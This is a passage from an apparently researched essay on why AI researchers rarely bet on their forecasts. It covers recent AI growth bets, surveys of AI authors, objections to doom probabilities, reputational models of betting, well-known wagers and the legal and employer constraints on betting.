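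These early results don't show that the fast side will win the remaining bets. Someone who bets that an event will happen by a deadline can win as soon as it happens, but the person betting against it usually has to wait until the deadline. MacAskill could collect as soon as the official figures show fast enough growth, whereas Moll can't collect until early 2034.

### The growth bet of August 2026

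The largest bet in the table took two days to arrange. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll proposed it on the social network X on 14 August, MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they agreed on the final wording on the 15th. It consists of three separate bets. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

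The fast-growth side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the old peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Under the terms, only human beings count as people, in case the official statistics ever add AI systems to the population. The bettors put no money in escrow and trust one another to pay. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute.

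The implied probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. Barnett's two growth bets also imply 20%, since he staked $1 for every $4 on the other side. But the 2026 bettors need only half as much growth as Barnett does, in one country rather than the whole world, and they have less than half as much time.

Tabarrok sided with Moll. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he recalled his line that a bet is a tax on bullshit, but he thought neither side was bullshitting.

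The bet also shows that someone who works at a lab can make a large public bet, at least on the growth of the whole economy. Most of the other people who put the chance of explosive growth above 20% probably never saw the offer, and Ho and Moll could stake only a limited amount, so it would be unfair to count everyone who didn't bet as having refused.

### Thousands of answers to surveys

AI researchers are much more willing to answer questions about the future than the table suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two large surveys. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) answered. The 2023 survey covered six leading conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered.

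In a small experiment, the organisers of the 2023 survey offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The group offered money answered substantially more often, and the organisers then offered $50 to everyone, with the option of sending it to charity. The payment was for respondents' time, so a wild guess earned as much as a careful estimate.

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2022 forecast had put that date at 2060. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

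Newer surveys ask less often for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take an unpaid survey in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who began the survey. The final data include 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited. Of those 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

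The survey asked respondents to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which was a separate category. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and they criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to predict things as if they had privileged knowledge. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which they think is nearly certain.

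There are three other recent surveys: one of 2,352 AI scientists, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, and one of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the survey of association members, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

### What an anonymous probability shows

Rob Bensinger, who writes about the dangers of AI, was puzzled by the 2022 results. He would have expected far more alarm in the researchers' public discussions if about half of them really thought their field had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. He suggested that the danger feels abstract to them, that they compare future AI with the harmless systems they know, and that each is waiting for someone else to speak first.

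One reply to Bensinger was that he had read too much into the numbers. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments about the future may have no settled estimate of the probability of extinction. She will give a number in a survey, but she doesn't use it to plan her career or decide what to say in public.

The surveys give some support to this reply. The 2023 organisers randomly split respondents into two halves. They asked one half for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other for its chance of happening by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. If everyone had then been offered an even bet that this would happen within 25 years, the first group should have taken it and the second should have bet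 against it.

The combined forecast for machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people did not reach 50% until 2116. That is nearly 70 years after the date for every task, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also had to discard answers from 206 people who made a milestone less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

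An anonymous probability shows roughly which way a researcher leans, but it is weak evidence of a belief firm enough to bet on. This helps explain why few bets come from the thousands of survey respondents who have rarely thought about the question, but not why researchers who give interviews about their timelines also rarely bet, since they have plainly thought about it.

### Peer review, panels and old wagers

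Academics also hold one another to account through peer review, in which specialists judge before publication whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. This works well for finished research, but no reviewer checks a remark in an interview that AGI is five years away. A researcher can therefore be careful in her papers and casual in her predictions without breaking any professional rule.

Forecasting panels are closer to bets than anonymous surveys are, because organisers can score each person's forecasts, though participants don't have to find an opponent or risk their own money. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the chances of various catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. It now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, whose forecasts about the next few years it can check.

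Scholars do sometimes bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that a growing population would make resources scarce. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference. If they had fallen, Ehrlich's side would pay. The prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The result didn't settle the larger argument, because Simon would have lost over many other ten-year periods.

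Physicists have bet for smaller stakes and often as a joke. Stephen Hawking bet Kip Thorne against black holes, for magazine subscriptions. In 1997 he and Thorne bet John Preskill an encyclopaedia that information that falls into a black hole is lost for good. Hawking conceded in 2004 and gave Preskill a baseball encyclopaedia. He also lost $100 to Gordon Kane by betting that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

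These bets show that academic custom allows wagers, even between famous scientists on the central questions of their field. But people tend to retell the same few examples, and no one thinks less of a physicist who has never made a bet. Custom can therefore explain why machine-learning professors rarely think to offer one, but it is a less convincing reason for turning down a specific offer with clear terms.

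Some people decline to bet even in circles where betting is normal. Grilo explained in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he wanted to win money for animal welfare. He later wrote that he had messaged several prominent people who were worried about AI to propose similar bets, without success. They may have disliked his terms or not shared the norm of betting, but his experience suggests that custom is only part of the explanation.

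### The objection to probabilities of doom

A researcher might also refuse on principle, because she thinks nobody can give a meaningful probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

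Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to count similar events in the past, as an insurer does with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no close precedent, and they think the usual comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, are no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but the risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and no comparable theory covers those. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

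Their main evidence came from the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The participants had studied the question and argued about it for months, yet few changed their minds.

A good record elsewhere doesn't help much either, because scoring rules barely punish someone who exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events. The Brier score, the squared error described earlier, would then be worse for the cautious forecaster by only

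0.01 × (0.01² / 3) ≈ 0.0000003

per event on average. The scores of individual events vary so much that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each of them to show the difference.

The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which favours the argument. If they answered the same questions, their scores would match exactly on 99% of them and most of the noise would cancel out, so tens of thousands of forecasts might be enough. But no human forecaster is likely to answer even that many, so the conclusion still holds.

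The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and say they object only to governments relying on these particular numbers. A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Forecasting researchers add that companies and governments will act on some view of the risk anyway, and that an explicit number at least lets people see who disagrees and by how much.

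Avoiding numbers is also hard. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. Their reply implies a limit of around 0.015% for a techno-optimist, even though they think nobody can measure that chance.

Their objection is convincing against treating 3% as a measurement. It is a good reason not to state a probability of extinction or take a bet that depends on one. But it doesn't justify refusing to bet on a test score, a company's revenue or economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts of such milestones are more achievable and more meaningful, provided the outcome is clear. Most of the bets in the table are of this kind, so a researcher who shares their doubts could still have taken either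 side.

### Scorekeepers nobody asked for

Even when researchers avoid bets, others may check their predictions. AI Forecast Ledger picks prominent public predictions about AI, sets a test for each and publishes a verdict with links to the evidence. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and found that only one, a forecast of an olympiad gold medal, had come true. The four that failed include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about AI writing 90% of code. The unsettled forecasts include predictions of human-level AI by the researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis.

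One success in five is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general because the site looks for the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Two AI models independently check the site's verdicts, which may catch factual mistakes but can't show that the test was fair.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site marked this as a miss because the number of US radiologists had grown by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is good evidence that his advice was bad, but it doesn't directly test his prediction about the technology, because hospitals might go on hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. In a bet, Hinton could have insisted on terms that compared the software's diagnoses with those of radiologists.

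## Whether losing a bet costs more than winning one brings

A researcher who likes the odds and can afford the stake may still refuse a bet because she is afraid of looking foolish. Losing in public may damage her standing more than winning would improve it, a difference known here as reputational asymmetry. Suppose a win would add g to her standing, a loss would cost her L, and she puts her chance of winning at p. At even money, with a stake too small to matter, the bet helps her on average only if

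p × g > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (g + L).

An even-money bet is worth taking for a researcher who cares only about the money if she is more than 50% sure of winning. If losing would hurt her four times as much as winning would help her, she has to be more than 80% sure.

The more confident she is, the more lopsided the effects on her reputation must be to justify refusing:

| Her own chance of winning | A loss must cost at least |
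|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1.5 times what a win brings |
| 70% | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

Someone who calls AGI by 2030 nearly certain can't plausibly say she avoids betting on it to protect her reputation, unless she thinks one lost bet would undo the credit from dozens of wins. That reason is plausible from someone who is only 70% sure of her forecast.

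A larger stake can make the bet more attractive. If each side stakes m dollars, and g and L are also in dollars, the threshold becomes (L + m) / (g + L + 2m). With g at $500 and L at $2,000, she needs to be 71% sure to accept a $500 bet but only 67% sure to accept a $1,000 bet. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, and a larger bet may also attract more attention, which would raise L.

Refusing a bet may harm her too. If r is the harm from refusing, the threshold for accepting falls to (L − r) / (g + L). With L at four times g and r equal to g, that is 60% instead of 80%. The betting norm works by raising r. People in the rationalist community notice when someone refuses a challenge, but in most university departments nobody would know that someone had been challenged.

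### Why fame makes a bet less attractive

The sizes of g and L depend on what readers thought beforehand. Suppose good forecasters win 80% of their bets and poor ones win 50%. Readers are 90% sure that a famous researcher is a good forecaster, and only 10% sure about an unknown blogger. Bayes' rule then gives these changes in the readers' opinion:

| | Before | After a win | After a loss | Threshold for p |
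|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Famous researcher | 90% | 93.5% | 78.3% | 77% |
| Unknown blogger | 10% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 53% |

The famous researcher would lose more than three times as much standing as she could gain, while the blogger's gain and loss are nearly equal. For both, a bet raises their standing on average only if they are more likely to win than readers already thought. Even if the famous researcher is an excellent forecaster, she may gain nothing on average, because readers already expect her to win.

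The bet also brings the blogger attention from people who had never heard of him, which may be worth having even if he loses. The researcher already has all the attention she wants, and beating an unknown opponent won't impress anyone.

This calculation assumes that readers take the odds into account. Someone who takes a bet with a 25% chance of winning because the payout is generous will usually lose, and such readers should hardly hold that against her. If readers just count wins and losses, long shots become very bad for her reputation. The same change in credibility may also matter more at some levels than at others. A researcher who advises a government might keep the job after a small drop in credibility but lose it after a larger one, and winning wouldn't get her a second job.

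### Safe forecasts and bold ones

Economists have studied similar incentives among investors and forecasters. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed why managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and employers judge each of them by the decision and its result. Smart managers tend to receive the same signals, because those signals reflect the truth, while less able managers receive noise. If the second manager chooses differently from the first, he therefore risks looking less able. If both make the same choice and it fails, employers attribute some of the failure to bad luck.

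An AI researcher who repeats the usual forecast in her field has the same protection. If she is wrong, so are most of her colleagues, and nobody will single her out. A bet removes this protection, even when her opinion is conventional, because the loss is recorded under her name.

Vagueness also protects forecasters. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares forecasters who want to seem well informed with forecasters who compete for a prize. Suppose a researcher in the first group works in a field that expects AGI in 2050. Her private evidence points to 2030, and she gives the two dates equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2040. If she announces 2040, readers who trust her can work out that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she thinks 2040 is the likeliest date, so she wants them to believe her evidence pointed there, and she can make them believe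 it by announcing 2045.

Readers who understand this temptation will stop taking exact dates at face value. In the published version, *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), once readers recognise the shading, the forecasts that remain are imprecise but no longer biased towards the consensus. "Within a few decades" is a forecast of this kind. A forecaster can therefore be vague without being dishonest, but a bet needs the kind of date she has learned to avoid.

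Competition for a prize has the opposite effect. If only the best forecast wins, forecasters exaggerate their differences, because someone who agrees with the crowd has to share the credit. Suppose 99 commentators back an outcome with a 60% chance and split the credit equally if it happens. Each can expect about 0.6% of it. A lone commentator who backs an outcome with a 5% chance can expect 5%, about eight times as much. Bold predictions about AI therefore make sense for people competing for attention, as long as everyone forgets the misses. A bet makes the misses harder to forget, so someone with good reason to make a bold prediction may have equally good reason not to bet on it.

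In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested part of this theory in a laboratory. Participants reported on an uncertain state of the world, and evaluators compared the reports with what turned out to be true. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when there was more uncertainty and when evaluators expected them to be truthful, though some results did not fit the theory. The effect of uncertainty is mildly encouraging for AI, where the consensus is weak. When the answer seems almost settled, a dissenter will probably turn out to be wrong, so she has more reason to hide what she thinks.

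Concern for reputation can also affect which bets people choose. Malliaris and Yan (2008), in *Nickels versus Black Swans*, used it to explain why fund managers like strategies that usually earn a little but occasionally lose heavily. A public bettor can make a similar choice by betting only on near-certainties, such as Caplan's bet against a Ron Paul presidency.

### What Barnett and Besiroglu lost

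In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance at more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was greatly exaggerated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by a deadline. Three were high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The others were:

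- a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad;
- a training run that used $1 billion of hardware or an equally extraordinary amount of computing;
- a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher almost as fast as a person, without breaking anything;
- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the period up to the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the period up to the start of 2030, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning.

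Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, and he thought his chances were better than that. If he loses, anyone who looks only at the result will see a failed prediction, although he thought a loss was likely.

That summer a Google model did surprisingly well on the mathematics test. Barnett downloaded the questions, found that many were simple, and cut his estimates to 50% for the first bet and 25% for the second. He also worried that people would use a loss to say he was deeply wrong and that his credibility would "blow up". One reader told him not to worry, because he had made a bet, "which is virtuous".

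By November he expected to lose. In a retrospective he reviewed each milestone and was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of them, though he still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot. He conceded in March 2023, before it was clear that AI had passed even two of the tests, because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid.

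The two bets cost them $1,000 in total. Their reputations seem to have suffered little, so Barnett's fears look exaggerated. Other users thanked him for his retrospective, and Caplan made a new bet with him four months after he conceded. There was some criticism. One reader asked, perhaps jokingly, whom to defer to now to believe in longer timelines, and another told Barnett to move his own forecasts much earlier. About three years after the offer, someone still remembered the lost bets and cited them as evidence that the critics of the original alarming post had been wrong.

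He was also able to keep part of his view despite losing. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022 while the bets were still running, he moved his forecasts earlier but allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. Without such obstacles, he was inclined to bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039. He still thought AI could do very well on tests long before it changed the economy.

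Just offering the bet drew criticism. Several readers called the offer misleading because it came without an argument for long timelines, and others disliked the odds. Barnett replied that good bets about AI are "really damn hard" to write, and that requiring an essay with each one would discourage people from offering them. But the offer also did some good, because it led the alarming post's writer to retract the post, say he regretted it, and praise the bet as a model of constructive discussion.

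Their experience suggests that losing isn't always ruinous. It is weaker evidence about other circles, because LessWrong is one of the few places where readers admire people for betting at all. A professor who lost the same $500 might find that her colleagues remembered the loss and didn't admire her for betting.

### Alexander's win

Scott Alexander's bet shows that even winning can be unpleasant. In June 2022 he bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms. A model would produce ten images for each of five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, at least one image was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. The writer Gwern would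 settle any disagreement.

After three months Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff check the pictures. They agreed that Imagen had succeeded on only one of the three prompts Alexander had claimed. Alexander then withdrew the announcement and agreed to wait, "rather than embarrass myself further".

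In January 2024 the checkers gave a newer model two out of five. Users of a prediction market had put the chance of an Alexander win by then at 62%, and some of them insulted Chen, who had only been trying to help. In June 2025 ChatGPT's image generator managed all five, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander announced the win on 8 July.

Vitor conceded but was unhappy with how Alexander had behaved. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390* that Vitor objected to him slightly changing the terms to suit the models' limitations, and to him making, withdrawing and apologising for the first victory claim without consulting Vitor. Alexander had not consulted Vitor about the second claim either. He agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

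Marcus accepted the bet's result but disputed the conclusion. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he had always thought it "a stupid bet", because developers can train a model to handle any set of published prompts. He argued that success on five of them didn't show that AI could reliably build a scene out of its parts. He asked the same model for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander another bet. Alexander replied that he had already discussed the model's trouble with harder prompts, and that it handled new prompts of the original difficulty perfectly well.

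Marcus was right that the bet couldn't settle the larger question. But it did test Vitor's prediction that the problem would remain unsolved, and Vitor was wrong. Alexander earned some credit for that, then lost part of it by being impatient. He could have avoided Vitor's criticism, so it isn't a good argument against betting. Marcus's criticism is harder to avoid, because critics can say of any test narrow enough for a bet that winning it proves very little. This lowers g even when the winner behaves perfectly.

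Vitor had much less to lose than Alexander, who had a large audience and years of writing about AI to defend. Marcus rudely called Vitor "some rando", but most readers did know him only from this bet.

In August 2026, Alexander revealed in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 by betting that superforecasters would not come to favour the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller, who bet on the same side, won a similar amount. The person or people who lost the money asked to remain anonymous. They may have wanted to hide their wealth or avoid a political argument, but their choice fits the view that people can be more reluctant to risk their reputation than a large sum. Anonymity reduces both g and L to roughly zero without changing the amount of money at stake.

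### The offers to Musk

Elon Musk has far more money than anyone else in these disputes, so he couldn't reasonably refuse a bet because of the stake. In 2022 he said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus challenged him to bet $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and entrepreneur, matched the stake. He and Marcus write that other experts raised the total to $500,000 within hours, and that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website beside the older one between Kurzweil and Kapor. An AI conference offered to host a debate. Wadhwa and Marcus had not heard from Musk by 3 June.

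Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk doesn't appear to have answered either challenge publicly.

The reputational model predicts his silence. Few people would have thought better of him for beating Marcus, but newspapers around the world would have reported a loss. Ignoring the offers did him almost no harm, because his admirers didn't expect him to accept. But Wadhwa and Marcus suspected that his forecasts were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches", which would explain his silence just as well. He may also never have considered the offers.

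His silence would be more informative if it had saved him from losing both bets. The 2025 prediction failed, so he was lucky or wise not to bet on it. The 2029 prediction is still open, and AI is much closer to passing several of Marcus's tests than it was in 2022, so he may have passed up a bet he would have won.

Well-known people also receive more challenges than they can answer. In *Some points on betting*, his contribution to the argument between Caplan, Tabarrok and Cowen, Dourado complained that people frequently bombarded him with belligerent or odd challenges to what he wrote. Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, which Dourado imagined must be exhausting. Someone who received 200 challenges a year and spent two hours on the terms of each would lose ten working weeks. Two hours is optimistic, given that Barnett and Besiroglu wrote detailed rules for seven milestones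 and still made mistakes.

A famous person who gets many challenges has good reason to ignore most of them, but that doesn't explain why she would never bet. She could publish one set of terms and accept the first serious opponent, as Barnett and Besiroglu did. This would also stop challengers from picking whichever of her remarks was easiest to attack. Dourado himself thought that the prospect of winning should often outweigh the drawbacks, so observers can still learn something from a refusal.

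He also worried that betting norms may lead people to repeat conventional opinions so that nobody asks them to bet. Some wild claims turn out to be true, and if people are afraid to make them, it may take longer to find out which. This objection is serious for AI, because researchers who expected rapid progress held an unusual view for years and were often closer to the truth than their critics. A norm that applies only to confident claims would do less damage, because people could still call an idea unlikely and explain why it deserves attention.

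### Being wrong without a bet

For most researchers, most of the risk in betting on a public prediction comes from the bet itself, because people seldom suffer for mistaken predictions alone. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, found experts quick to explain away their misses. Musk's promised robotaxis were years late when Wadhwa and Marcus complained that people still listened to him. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists came to look mistaken, but he went on to share a Nobel Prize.

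The model can include this by counting only what the bet adds. Let a win in a public bet bring 1 unit of standing and a loss cost 4, as before. If the researcher makes the same prediction without betting, suppose she gains 0.5 when she is right and loses 1 when she is wrong. Betting then adds 0.5 to her gain and 3 to her loss, so she needs to be more than

3 / (0.5 + 3) ≈ 86%

sure. This is even higher than the original 80%, because she can get half the credit for being right without betting. If a mistaken prediction cost her 3 units anyway, the bet would add only 1 to her loss, and the threshold would fall to 67%. Websites that grade public forecasts may therefore make people more willing to bet, by making it harder to be wrong quietly.

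This explains why a researcher would refuse to bet, but it doesn't excuse her. Wanting credit for her successes and no blame for her failures is sensible, but it gives her readers good reason to discount what she says. Tabarrok's tax is meant for this situation. Caplan's harsher conclusion, that people who won't bet know they are ignorant, doesn't follow. If the threshold is 86%, someone who is 80% sure will refuse, even though 80% is a strong opinion about the future of AI.

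### How to measure the asymmetry

The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and the cases of Barnett, Alexander and Musk can't be used to estimate the real one. Only people who thought they could bear a loss would have bet. Readers who stopped trusting Barnett had no reason to post a comment saying so. Barnett also both lost a bet and was wrong about AI, and some people would have thought less of him for being wrong even if he hadn't bet.

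A better study would follow people who bet and won, people who bet and lost, and people who made similar predictions without betting and turned out right or wrong. Researchers could track invitations, citations, funding and press coverage before and after each result. Bets decided by a trivial detail would be especially useful, because the winners and losers should otherwise be much alike. For example, if Alexander's deadline had fallen in January 2024, one more correct picture would have won him the bet.

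An experiment would be quicker. Readers could see the same failed forecast about AI, with or without a lost bet and attributed to a famous or unknown author, and then rate the author's judgement. The same test with successful forecasts would measure g. The experiment should test machine-learning academics, laboratory managers and LessWrong users separately, since they may react very differently.

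Economists can also infer what forecasters care about from the forecasts they publish, if they publish regularly. In *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) review the evidence on financial analysts and illustrate how to estimate a model in which forecasters care about reputation, contests and bias. Analysts are convenient to study because many of them repeatedly predict the same company's earnings. AI researchers rarely forecast the same quantity twice, so they would have to produce a long series of dated predictions before economists could study them this way.

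The most direct test would be to offer a group of researchers identical bets and promise half the group anonymity. If many more accepted in the anonymous half, fear for their reputations would be holding the others back. The difference in acceptance rates would understate L, because anonymity also removes the credit for winning.

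## Whether law, employers and manners stand in the way

A researcher who declines a bet to protect her reputation can rarely prove that this was her reason. A claim that betting is illegal or that her employer forbids it is easier to check, because other people can look up the statute and sometimes the staff rules.

### Private bets in British law

In Great Britain, if two researchers bet each other £500 on the date of AGI, the winner can sue for the money. Section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* provides that a contract's connection with gambling doesn't prevent its enforcement, and according to the Act's official notes, courts can enforce a gambling debt like any other debt. Ordinary contract law still applies, so a bet may be void because of a mistake, illegality on other grounds or the parties' lack of intent to be bound. The last exception could apply to a bet that began as a joke on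 social media.

The bet isn't a crime either. Section 296(3) of the *Gambling Act 2005* exempts people who make, accept or offer a bet "otherwise than in the course of a business" from the main offences of providing gambling and using premises for it. The exemption covers an open challenge on a personal blog as well as a bet with an agreed opponent.

An act of 1845 made wagers void in Britain, and courts did not enforce them until a new law replaced it in September 2007. People kept betting during those 160 years, though only honour obliged the loser to pay. Ireland's *Gambling Regulation Act 2024* rules out contract claims over bets with licensed bookmakers, who could not stay in business if people bet only when a court would enforce the bet.

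Researchers who bet on AI don't seem to need an enforceable contract, since even the large growth bet of August 2026 relies on trust. Someone who doesn't trust her opponent can ask to be paid in advance, as Caplan was by Barnett in their exam bet. So the lack of legal enforcement is a poor reason to refuse a bet, except perhaps one with a stranger that runs for many years.

British law gives less help against an opponent with inside information. The Gambling Commission can cancel a bet that was "substantially unfair", for instance because one side supplied misleading information, but only if a licensed operator accepted or arranged the bet. An outsider who loses a private bet to a laboratory employee would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

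### Charity and play money in the United States

Much of American gambling law is state law, and not all states treat private wagers the same way, so an American researcher may reasonably be unsure whether her bet is legal. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* simplifies the law when it describes the country as "a nation that outlaws private gambling".

Long Bets, the website where Kurzweil and Kapor registered their bet on the Turing test, deals with the legal problem by turning the stakes into donations. Each side gives the foundation at least $200 at the start, and neither gets it back. When the bet ends, the money goes to the winner's chosen charity, although the foundation says it can't legally guarantee this. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the charity rule keeps the site legal in the United States. This isn't a legal opinion, and the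 same reasoning may not protect two people who merely promise each other that the loser will donate.

The site's other rules make it expensive. A bet must last at least two years, publishing a prediction costs $50, and the foundation keeps half the growth of the invested stakes. Gwern calculated how sure a bettor must be for this to make sense. He assumed that she could invest her stake b herself at 7% a year and donate it later, while the stakes at Long Bets would grow at only 3%. If p is her chance of winning and the bet lasts t years, her charity gets more from the bet on average only if

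p × 2b × 1.03ᵗ > b × 1.07ᵗ, which means p > ½ × (1.07/1.03)ᵗ.

The bettor has to be 54% sure for a two-year bet and 73% sure for a ten-year bet. The threshold passes 100% at a little over 18 years, and beyond that even a certain win would give her charity less than saving the money would. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet runs for about 27 years. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk makes different assumptions and estimates that a 30-year bet costs the equivalent of a 41% fee. He thinks the site makes most sense for people who trust each other very little.

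Few people have used it. Gwern counted 29 registered bets on all subjects by February 2017, about two a year since the launch almost 15 years earlier. He blamed the costs, the lack of publicity and a rule requiring even odds.

The rule requiring even odds is partly a matter of manners. The foundation explains that "odds-making is for gamblers", and that a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms. But the rule also excludes a lot of disagreement about AI. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40% and another thinks it is 5%. At even odds, both would want to bet against it. At 4:1 they could bet with each other, because the implied probability of 20% lies between their estimates. Neither Marcus and Brundage's bet at 10:1 nor the growth bet at 4:1 would have qualified for the site. Bettors can sometimes get around the rule by choosing a later date, by which the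 first researcher thinks AGI will probably arrive and the second doesn't.

Researchers can avoid the problem of gambling for cash by using play money. Manifold has run a programme that let users turn their play-money balances into donations to more than 30 charities, and forecasters on Metaculus compete for points. A researcher whose only worry was gambling law could post forecasts on either site under her own name, or make a bet in which the loser only has to concede publicly. The law may deter a cautious American from betting cash, but it doesn't explain why she makes no scored forecasts. It also doesn't stop anyone from publicly saying in advance what would change their mind.

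### An OpenAI dismissal and a Google prosecution

Staff at AI labs have more to fear from their employers. Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had fired someone for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Wired reported the firing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of that report. A spokesperson said company policy prohibits employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

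The data firm Unusual Whales suspects there were many more. It flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that had bet on events at OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that employees were behind the accounts. The firm was looking for new accounts with large bets, and an outsider who had heard a rumour might also open an account and bet heavily.

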